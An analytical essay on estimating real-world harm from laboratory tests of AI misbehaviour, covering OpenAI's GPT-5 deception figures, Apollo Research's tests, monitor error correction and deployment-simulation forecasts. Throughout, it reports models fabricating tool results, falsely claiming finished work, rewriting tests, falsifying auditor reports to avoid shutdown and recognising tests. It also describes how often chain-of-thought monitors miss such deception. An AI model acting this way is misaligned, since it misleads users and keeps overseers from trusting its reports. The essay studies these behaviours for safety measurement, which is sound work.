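# Estimating real-world harm from laboratory tests of AI misbehaviour

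## The steps between a test result and a harm

AI developers and outside researchers run laboratory tests to measure how often a model misbehaves by deceiving a user, gaming a task or helping with something harmful. The result is usually a percentage. Regulators, users and the developers themselves mostly want to know how many people or systems the model will harm once it is in use. Estimating that from a test result requires information the test does not contain, chiefly how often the tested situations come up in real use and what happens after the model responds. Usage data, meaning records or summaries of what people and software do with a deployed model, can provide part of this information.

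### What a propensity test measures

Evaluators distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do when it has the chance (its propensity), as in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). *Thinking about propensity evaluations* illustrates the difference with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually refused to write harmful content but did so when users tricked it past its restrictions.

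A propensity test uses many inputs to put a model in situations where a particular misbehaviour is possible. A grader, either a person or another model, labels whether each response shows the behaviour, and the share of runs that show it is the evaluation rate. To test for deception, a tester might give the model a search tool that returns no results, ask for a summary of the findings, and count the runs in which the model makes findings up. To test for reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of a task without doing the task, the tester might ask for a program that passes a set of automatic checks and count the runs in which the model rewrites the checks. To test for harmful compliance, the tester asks for things the developer's policy forbids, such as a message meant to frighten a former partner, and counts how often the model complies.

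Testers choose situations like these because they are likely to produce failures. If a model misbehaves in 1 response out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 responses will most likely contain no misbehaviour, so the tester learns nothing about when or why it happens. Good behaviour under easy conditions is also weak evidence of good behaviour under hard ones. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests 24 models on 904 scenarios, therefore focuses on situations where behaving well has a drawback, such as when honesty risks embarrassment or a refusal disappoints the user. Even so, scores for several behaviours, including harmful content, bunched at the top of the scale, either because the models handle those cases well or because the scenarios were too easy.

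OpenAI ran into the same ceiling and built a harder test set from cases that its existing models were handling badly. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety document for an April 2026 model, OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average production traffic (the real requests a deployed model receives and its responses to them). On the hard set for harassment, GPT-5.5 produced disallowed output in 17.8% of cases. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The ratio of these figures, about 1 in 320, is not the share of turns that involve harassment, because OpenAI selected the hard cases for their difficulty, while ordinary traffic also contains many mild requests on the same subject that the model handles without trouble. OpenAI also calls the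 traffic estimate experimental and reports sometimes significant biases in it.

An evaluation rate thus depends on both the model and the inputs, and a tester can change it greatly by changing the inputs. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, scores one propensity test three ways: with no pressure on the model; under maximum pressure, with the forbidden tool given a revealing name ("use_fake_data"); and under maximum pressure, with the tool given a neutral name ("use_synthetic_data"). Which is closest to real use depends on how much pressure real tasks put on the model and what engineers call their tools, and the test can't measure either.

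### The chain as a formula

The missing steps fit into one line. Over a stated period, such as a week:

**Expected harms = sum over trigger situations of (number of occurrences) × (rate of the behaviour there) × (share not stopped by safeguards or people) × (probability of harm given the behaviour, less the baseline)**

In symbols, with *i* standing for each kind of trigger situation, this is H = Σᵢ nᵢ · rᵢ · uᵢ · (hᵢ − bᵢ). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely similar formula, multiplying how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. For cyberattacks, it breaks this down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per successful attack. The formula above divides the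 middle of the chain into the model's part and the part played by whatever stands between the model and the victim, because a propensity test covers only the model's part.

*Number of occurrences.* A trigger situation is a circumstance in use in which the behaviour can occur, such as a broken tool or a user in crisis. Exposure is how often such situations arise and how many people or systems they reach. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and notes that for most kinds of AI harm, exposure data either do not exist or are not public.

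Estimates of harm usually use the evaluation rate as the rate of the behaviour in real use. It is a fair substitute if the test inputs resemble the trigger situation as it arises in use, the rate has been corrected for the grader's mistakes, and the model does not act differently because it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) sets out to measure this last problem, known as evaluation awareness.

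*Share not stopped.* Filters block some responses, and people notice others and discard them. OpenAI's 0.056% figure excludes every safeguard except the model's own training, so the company expects the true rate in production to be lower. An analyst has to measure this share on responses that show the behaviour, because a filter's performance on ordinary text doesn't predict how many of them it will stop. The responses that get through also tend to differ from those that are caught. A filter that removes the blatant cases leaves the subtle ones, which may be more or less likely to hurt someone.

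The formula subtracts a baseline from the probability of realised harm. Realised harm is injury, loss or a violation of rights that has happened. An invented legal citation could lead to harm, and the harm is realised if a client loses a case because of it. The baseline is how much of the same harm would have occurred without the model. For example, a person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot might have found the same advice on a web forum. The difference can be negative if people would have fared worse without the model. Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline separately, by asking what attackers achieve with little or no use of AI. They also report a "paucity of data" on realised harm that can be linked directly to AI systems, and they fill most of the gap with structured expert judgement.

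In an invented example, a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a week and has an evaluation rate of 10% for some behaviour. Safeguards and alert users stop half of the cases, and 1 in 50 of the rest leads to a harm that would not otherwise have occurred. The two columns differ only in how common the trigger situation is.

| Invented figures, per week | Trigger in 1 of 10,000 conversations | Trigger in 1 of 100 conversations |
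|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Trigger situations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Behaviour occurs (10%) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Not stopped (half) | 500 | 50,000 |
| Harms beyond the baseline (1 in 50) | 10 | 1,000 |

The test result is the same in both columns, but the first has 10 harms a week and the second has 1,000. If the developer in the second column cut the evaluation rate from 10% to 1%, a large improvement by the standards of such tests, they would still cause ten times as much harm as the developer in the first column, who changed nothing.

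Errors also multiply along the chain. If an analyst knows both the exposure and the probability of harm only to within a factor of ten either way, the result could be a hundred times too high or too low. Murray and colleagues give every term a range and run simulations that draw from those ranges, which produces a spread of possible losses. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to give no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, and they count that abstention as a finding. Neither method corrects for a trigger situation that nobody listed, which adds nothing to the estimate however common it is.

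The formula also counts every harm equally, whether it is an embarrassing email or a death. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which suggests weighting each harm by its severity and adding up the results. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that this procedure can rate a catastrophic harm as a minimal risk if its probability is tiny. They read the Act as putting severity first and considering probability afterwards, only for harms that are grave enough. This implies running the formula separately for each grade of harm and not adding the results together.

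### Hazard, risk and the denominator

The practice of estimating exposure as a separate step comes from chemical and drug safety, where specialists distinguish a hazard from a risk. The preamble to *Occupational Exposure as a Firefighter* (2023), from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC names hazards even where the risk appears low in some settings, partly because nobody has documented exposure levels in many populations. To estimate risk, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) follows four steps from a 1983 report by the National Research Council: identify the hazard, establish how the response varies with the dose, assess exposure, and combine the three into a statement of risk. EPA's *Conducting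 a Human Health Risk Assessment* describes exposure assessment as estimating the magnitude, frequency and duration of people's contact with an agent, including how many people are exposed and of what kind. Where EPA assumes that risk rises in a straight line with dose, it multiplies exposure by a "slope factor" to get the excess lifetime cancer risk, meaning the part that results from the exposure. Drug regulators receive reports of harm without a reliable measure of total exposure, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that such reports cannot be used to estimate how often side effects occur.

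A propensity test most resembles the first of EPA's steps, and it also covers a little of the second when the tester varies the pressure on the model. How much a test can establish by itself is in dispute. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) states one side in its title.

Analysts who count AI incidents, like drug regulators, lack a denominator, the total needed to turn a count of bad events into a rate. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how often harm occurs per use. They propose that analysts first write down a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. One of their own questions is, of the conversations each calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal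 thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage the user or fail to discourage them?

Their search of a public database of news reports for matching cases shows why this discipline is needed. They counted 2 cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were individual cases. The others were three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from entries that were not individual cases, and it is little evidence that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

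### The choice of unit

A deployment rate is the share of responses, conversations, users or tasks in real use that show a behaviour, and the figure can depend heavily on which unit is used. In another invented case, one response in 10,000 shows the behaviour, a conversation contains ten responses, and a regular user has 200 conversations a year. If the failures occur at random, about 1 conversation in 1,000 contains one, and about 18% of regular users meet at least one within the year. If the failures instead cluster, so that all ten responses fail in any conversation that has a failure, the rate per conversation is 1 in 10,000 and the share of users falls to about 2%. The rate per response is 0.01% in both cases. For software agents, which work through many separate actions, the same rate per action would mean that about 3% of 300-action tasks contain a failure, again if failures occur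 at random.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, which offsets most of the gain. The per-claim figure is relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a particular sentence, and the per-response figure to someone who acts on whole answers.

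The units in the formula have to match. If occurrences are counted in conversations, the rate of the behaviour must be per conversation. An analyst who multiplies a rate per message by a number of conversations will be wrong by a factor of up to the number of messages in each conversation. The right unit also depends on the kind of harm. A rate per task suits a deleted database, because a single task causes the deletion. Other harms build up through repeated contact. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly, so that the harm looks negligible when measured per post.

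Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act leaves providers room to choose which probability of harm to estimate. A provider could estimate the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm, which is usually low, or the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year, which is much higher. A provider could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. They call this "risk hacking" and recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability.

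## Deception by GPT-5: test results beside real conversations

The *GPT-5 System Card*, which OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, reports how often two models deceived in laboratory tests and estimates how often they deceive in ordinary use. The models are gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers, and o3, the reasoning model it replaced. Readers can use the two sets of figures to check whether test results, and improvements from one model to the next, carry over to real conversations.

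### Tests built around impossible tasks

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". Its older model o3 sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it had not, or made up past experiences. OpenAI suspects that training is partly the cause, because a model that fools a fallible grader earns the same reward as one that does the work.

To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it. OpenAI chose three settings in which earlier models had done badly: coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access; questions that needed a tool, such as web search, when the tool was switched off or returned errors; and requests that lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about. The tests used the same kinds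 of situation. For the missing-image test, OpenAI took CharXiv, an existing set of questions about images, and removed every image.

To estimate deception in ordinary use, OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor is a model that reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and flags signs of deception.

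| Share of responses | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Improvement (o3 ÷ gpt-5-thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Representative conversations (monitor flags) | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

A fourth test, AbstentionBench, consists of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are ill-posed or unanswerable. o3 declined 44% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 53%, so the failure rate fell only from 56% to 47%, a factor of 1.2. Answering an unanswerable question is not always deception by OpenAI's definition, but the small gain suggests that the large gains on other tests were partly specific to the situations OpenAI had trained on.

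### Why neither the level nor the ratio carried over

The test and conversation rates differ because every test run contains a trigger situation and most real conversations do not. The flagged rate in conversations combines exposure and propensity, the first two terms of the chain formula, and OpenAI does not report them separately. If broken tools were the only source of deception and the test rate held in real use, about 19% of gpt-5-thinking's responses would have to involve a broken tool to produce a flagged rate of 2.1%. The equivalent figure for o3 is 8%. Exposure to broken tools should not differ that much between two models serving similar users with similar tools, so either other situations contribute substantially, or the models respond differently to real and simulated broken tools.

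The improvement ratio looks safer to carry over, since exposure is the same for both models and ought to cancel. It cancels only if there is a single kind of trigger situation. With several, the overall improvement is a weighted average:

**Overall improvement = Σᵢ wᵢ · (old rate in situation i ÷ new rate in situation i)**

The weight *wᵢ* is the share of the new model's deceptive responses that come from situation *i*. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest value. Any mixture of the three tested situations, at the tested rates, would therefore give an improvement of at least 2.8, but the improvement in the conversations was 2.3. Taken at face value, the gap means that some of the deception in real use comes from situations that improved less than any of the three tested. If those situations had not improved at all, they would account for at least a quarter of gpt-5-thinking's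 remaining deception. They would account for most of it if, in addition, the tested situations had together improved as much as the broken-tools test did.

Two other results in the same system card help to show when an improvement carries over to real conversations. On three measures of factual error built from public test questions, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, but on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations its error rate per claim was 65% lower, a factor of 2.9. The second result concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On a fixed test set, gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model that does not reason at length, scored 2.8 times better than its predecessor, GPT-4o. In early trials on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, or factors of 3.2 and 4.

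The sycophancy test thus roughly predicted the improvement, though it understated it. OpenAI had written that test to resemble production traffic and had trained the model against sycophancy on conversations representative of production. In the deception work, by contrast, both the training and the tests concentrated on a few situations known to cause trouble. One success is weak evidence for a rule, especially since OpenAI calls the live measurement preliminary, but it fits the explanation above.

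OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1, but did worse on two tests. On the coding test, the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. On the missing-image test, it rose from 34% to 89% when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and to 54% when it did not. According to OpenAI, the model put the formatting instruction ahead of admitting that it had no image. In some of the coding tasks, the model tried to write a whole missing codebase from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign. Someone who had only these tests would have expected GPT-5.2 to deceive more users than GPT-5.1 did.

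GPT-5.1 scored about the same as gpt-5-thinking on coding (17.6% and 17%) and on broken tools (9.4% and 11%), but its flagged rate in traffic was more than three times as high. OpenAI may have changed the monitor or its categories between the two measurements, which would explain part of the difference. New behaviours could also explain some of it. The system card for a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, lists two that the company had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The tests described above weren't designed to detect either.

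### Apollo Research's separate tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports average rates of covert action, Apollo's term for deceptive behaviour, of 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5 across 24 test environments. These rates are close to the 4.8% and 2.1% that OpenAI's monitor flagged in conversations, so a reader could easily take one pair as confirmation of the other.

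The agreement is probably a coincidence. Apollo's average depends on which environments it chose and how it defined deception in each. After the system card came out, Apollo adopted a stricter definition for one environment, an impossible coding task, and the rate there dropped from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments count equally, that one change lowers the average by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly as much as GPT-5's remaining average of 2.46%.

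GPT-5 deceived less than o3 on average, but more in one environment. There, the model takes measurements, such as a refrigerator's temperature, and reports them to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the instructions stressed that nothing but the goal mattered. The figures for o3 were 0% and 1%. An analyst who expected GPT-5 to be used mainly for compliance reporting would therefore rank it as more deceptive than o3.

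Apollo also looked for evaluation awareness and found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and recognised a test of its honesty or ethics in 14%. Apollo first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often in samples where it showed this awareness. After improving its graders, it found that differences between environments explained the pattern, and that awareness and deception were not significantly related within most environments. It still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in use. Comparing the test results with OpenAI's traffic figures does not settle the question, because rarer triggers would lower the rate of deception in traffic whether or not the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

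### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

The monitor makes mistakes, so the rate at which it flags responses can differ from the actual rate of deception. OpenAI checked it on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated a precision of 81% (the share of flagged cases that are deceptive) and a recall of 84% (the share of deceptive cases that are flagged). The simplest correction multiplies the flagged rate by precision and divides by recall. The monitor flags 210 of every 10,000 gpt-5-thinking responses. If 81% of those are deceptive, that makes 170, and if those 170 are 84% of all the deceptive responses, the total is about 202, or 2.0%. The same correction takes o3 from 4.8% to 4.6%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the flagged rates appear to be about right.

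This correction is unsound, because precision depends on how common deception is in the data, and OpenAI does not state how much of its internal dataset was deceptive. Suppose 500 of 1,000 conversations were deceptive and the monitor caught 420 of them. If those 420 were 81% of all flags, the monitor also flagged about 99 of the 500 honest conversations, a false-alarm rate of nearly 20%. At that rate, it would flag nearly 20% of real traffic even if the model never deceived anyone, but it flagged only 2.1%. So either the dataset was far from half deceptive, or the monitor raises far fewer false alarms on real traffic, in which case its precision there could be quite different from 81%.

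A standard correction from medical statistics, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, avoids precision and uses the false-alarm rate instead. In the form given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), with the false-alarm rate written as *f*, it is:

**True rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (recall − f)**

The numerator removes the flags that honest responses would produce anyway, and dividing by the denominator raises the estimate to account for the cases the monitor misses. The table below shows *f*, calculated from OpenAI's precision and recall for several possible make-ups of the internal dataset, and the resulting estimate for each model.

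| Deceptive share of the internal dataset (assumed) | Implied false-alarm rate | gpt-5-thinking, corrected | o3, corrected | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7% | impossible | impossible | – |
| 20% | 4.9% | impossible | impossible | – |
| 10% | 2.2% | impossible | 3.2% | – |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 2.6 |

"Impossible" marks rows where the implied false alarms alone would exceed the number of flags. The published figures are consistent only if less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or if the false-alarm rate does not transfer. The last column also weakens the earlier inference about the improvement ratio, because false alarms add the same amount to both models' flagged rates and so pull the ratio towards 1. A false-alarm rate of only 0.6% would be enough to raise the improvement in conversations to the coding test's 2.8, so the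 coding result may have carried over but been hidden by the monitor's errors. Matching the missing-image test's 9.7 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.8%, which would leave gpt-5-thinking with almost no real deception.

Dividing the flagged rate by the monitor's recall gives an upper limit on the true rate, because any false alarms would only lower it. The limit is 2.1% ÷ 0.84, or 2.5%, for gpt-5-thinking, and 5.7% for o3. These limits hold only if the monitor's recall is as high on real traffic as on the internal dataset. It may be lower, because someone had to recognise the deceptive conversations in the dataset to label them, and subtle cases are harder to recognise. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied AI agents that handle transactions for customers, found that a grader in production had a recall of about 0.2, counted by type of defect and not by message. If OpenAI's monitor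 had the same recall on real traffic, the limit for gpt-5-thinking would be above 10%.

Comparing the two models also requires assuming that the grader makes errors at the same rates on each, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. In a section added to the system card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that, on a separate set of tests, gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought gave a monitor more useful evidence than o3's did. If that also held in these conversations, the monitor missed a larger share of o3's deception than of gpt-5-thinking's, and the real improvement was larger than the difference between the flagged rates.

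OpenAI could resolve most of this by checking a random sample of the traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation cases by the same sampling design as the data, because error rates measured on a set assembled for convenience can make the correction wrong. Reviewing a few hundred flagged responses would directly measure the monitor's precision in traffic. Measuring recall would take more reviewing. If the simple correction were right, about 32 of the 9,790 unflagged responses in every 10,000 would be deceptive, so a reviewer would have to read about 300 to find one.

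### What the monitor counted

The 2.1% covers a wide range of conduct. OpenAI later listed some of the categories: lying about which tools the model ran or what they returned, fabricating facts or citations, sounding more confident in the answer than in the reasoning behind it, gaming the task, and claiming to work in the background when it was not. An answer that is slightly too confident may do a user no harm, whereas a user who waits a day for a report that nobody is writing has lost time.

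OpenAI acknowledges that some of the cases were relatively minor and others more concerning. Deception fell in every category it measured except one, in which the model decides not to cite sources despite instructions to do so. In many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite, so the model broke an instruction but probably misled nobody. The overall rate counts such a case the same as an invented test result, so it is a poor guide to severity. It could fall even as a change in the mix of cases makes things worse for users.

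The rate is per response, so 50 responses from gpt-5-thinking would include about one flagged response on average, though flags may cluster in certain kinds of task. OpenAI gives no figures on what happened next, such as whether users noticed the false claim, acted on it, or lost time or money. In the chain formula, the estimate covers exposure and the model's behaviour, but not the share that people or safeguards stop, the probability of harm or the baseline. OpenAI has since tried to forecast such rates before release, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but those forecasts also cover only the model's behaviour, not its consequences.

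### Dividing by ten

For another behaviour, biased answers, OpenAI divides a test score by a fixed number to estimate how its models behave in ordinary use. Its first-person fairness test checks whether a model gives stereotyped answers depending on the user's name. The user gives a name more common among men or among women and asks for something like a fairytale, and GPT-4o grades the differences between the answers. OpenAI chose the test's 600-plus prompts because an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias on them. The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes the prompts as an order of magnitude more difficult than standard production traffic (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI expects its models to be about ten times less biased in typical use, and divides the result by 10. The published score for o3 was 0.006, so the score on the test itself was about 0.06. OpenAI still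 divided by 10 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, although by then it described its models only as "less biased" in typical use.

To justify the number, OpenAI would need to measure the same model's bias rate on both the hard prompts and ordinary traffic, and show that the ratio stays near ten across models. It had a method for measuring the rate on ordinary traffic. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took real first messages from ChatGPT users and generated answers to each under different user names. They counted how often a pair of answers matched a harmful stereotype and subtracted how often a pair reversed it, so that random variation between answers would cancel out. On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model they tested.

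That result is hard to reconcile with the divisor. If o3 was no more biased on ordinary chats than those earlier models, and if the two scores are on the same scale, its test score of about 0.06 should be divided by at least 60. OpenAI may define the scores differently, or o3 may be more biased, but the system card doesn't include a calculation that readers could use to determine which.

The study also gives reasons to expect the ratio to vary between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Prompts chosen because GPT-4o-mini did badly on them will tend to be harder for it than for a model with different weaknesses. Rates were also roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written. ChatGPT had access to the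 user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time, so the rate across all chats would be lower still. OpenAI does not state whether its factor of ten allows for this. Eloundou and colleagues say they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

The deception figures show how far a divisor can move. Dividing each test rate by the same model's flagged rate in traffic gives the number that would have converted one into the other:

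| Divisor needed | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 9.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Missing image (strict format for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) | 18.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 56 |

OpenAI may have changed the tests and the monitor between the first two models and the last two, so comparisons between the two pairs are only approximate. Dividing the test rate by ten would have given 4.7% for o3 on the coding test, very close to the flagged rate of 4.8%. The same method would have given 0.9% for gpt-5-thinking on the missing-image test, when the flagged rate was 2.1%, and 8.9% for GPT-5.2 on the strict version of that test, when the flagged rate was 1.6%. All three divisors fell between o3 and gpt-5-thinking because OpenAI trained the newer model on the situations in the tests, and its test rates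 dropped faster than its rate in traffic. The same could happen with the fairness prompts. If developers work on the cases that a hard test exposes, those cases will no longer be ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, and a divisor that was right for the first model will make later models look better than they are.

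## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

OpenAI's monitor measured deception in conversations that resembled real use, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs such figures before the public has used it. OpenAI therefore takes conversations that users had with the current model and has the new model write the next response, which is called resampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 and revised in July, describes the whole procedure, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. Because the conversations are an ordinary sample, trigger situations appear in them about as often as in real use, and nobody has to list them in advance.

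### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
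4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the grader that will detect each one.
5. The share of replayed responses that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that behaviour, stated per 100,000 assistant turns (single responses by the model).
6. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

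The graders are copies of GPT-5 Thinking with different instructions. Each labels only the last response in a conversation, and the graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's chain of thought. Both the forecast and the outcome come from these graders' labels, so comparing the two tests whether the replay predicts what the graders will flag. If the graders overlook some kind of deception, neither figure will include it, and the forecast will still look accurate.

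The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The study tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes, such as harassment, sexual content or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine concern conduct, such as lying about tools, inventing facts or remarking in the chain of thought about being tested.

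The sample contains only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), and Codex, its coding agent. It also excludes conversations with file attachments, which the researchers' software could not process. A forecast of 30 cases per 100,000 turns therefore can't simply be applied to all the responses OpenAI's models produce. People may well use temporary chats for more sensitive matters, and programs that call the model automatically may put it in different situations.

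### Which way the rates moved

The researchers first tested whether replaying past conversations could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common, and compared this method with using the difficult prompts from OpenAI's system cards. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the replay predicted the right direction in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

The opening figure of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* shows that these percentages represent 12 and 7 out of 13 cases. All 13 concern disallowed content, because the difficult prompts cover only nine categories, all of them disallowed content. With the other categories included, the simulation's predictions were correct 84% of the time.

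The methods differ in only five cases, three of them on extremism. No model in the series produced any disallowed output on the difficult prompts about extremism, so the test showed no change between models, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. That is fair when a test can no longer distinguish between models, but the underlying events are very rare. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 amounts to about four conversations in a sample of 200,000. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 7.

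Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The others come from retrospective studies of earlier releases. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than 1.5×, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, not much better than chance. This is unsurprising for small changes, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot, so the 92% overstates how far it could trust a predicted rise or fall.

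### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 combinations of behaviour category and model release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post that announced the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

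Both figures are less impressive than they seem. For GPT-5.4, the categories range from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 turns, so any method that ranks common categories above rare ones will have a high correlation. One such method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this simpler method, which uses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

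The two methods made different mistakes, as this selection from the 20 categories shows:

| Cases per 100,000 turns | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 | Old rate |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | Simulation |
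| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | Old rate |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | Old rate |
| Needless confirmations | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | Simulation |

The best forecast was of lying about tools. GPT-5.4 misreported or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A developer who assumed the old rate would hold would have missed the increase.

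Some of the simulation's errors are consistent enough to correct. Its harassment forecasts were each a little over half the real rate: 38.6 per 100,000 against 70.4 for GPT-5.1, 29.2 against 56.0 for GPT-5.2, and 36.5 against 63.4 for GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute part of their results to a fixed bias of this kind, which matters most when the real rate has hardly changed, because the old rate is then an excellent guide.

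### The preregistered comparison

For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses, publicly recording their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They hypothesised first that the simulation would predict better than the previous model's rates, and second that it would predict better than estimates based on the difficult prompts.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count. If graders flag *K* of *N* responses and the forecast rate was *p*, then:

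**Score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] ÷ N**

Lower scores are better. A forecast of zero would get an infinitely bad score if a single case occurred, so the researchers added half a case to every count before turning it into a rate. To compare two methods, they averaged the difference in scores across all categories. They then calculated how often the average would favour the simulation at least as strongly if each category's difference were equally likely to favour either method.

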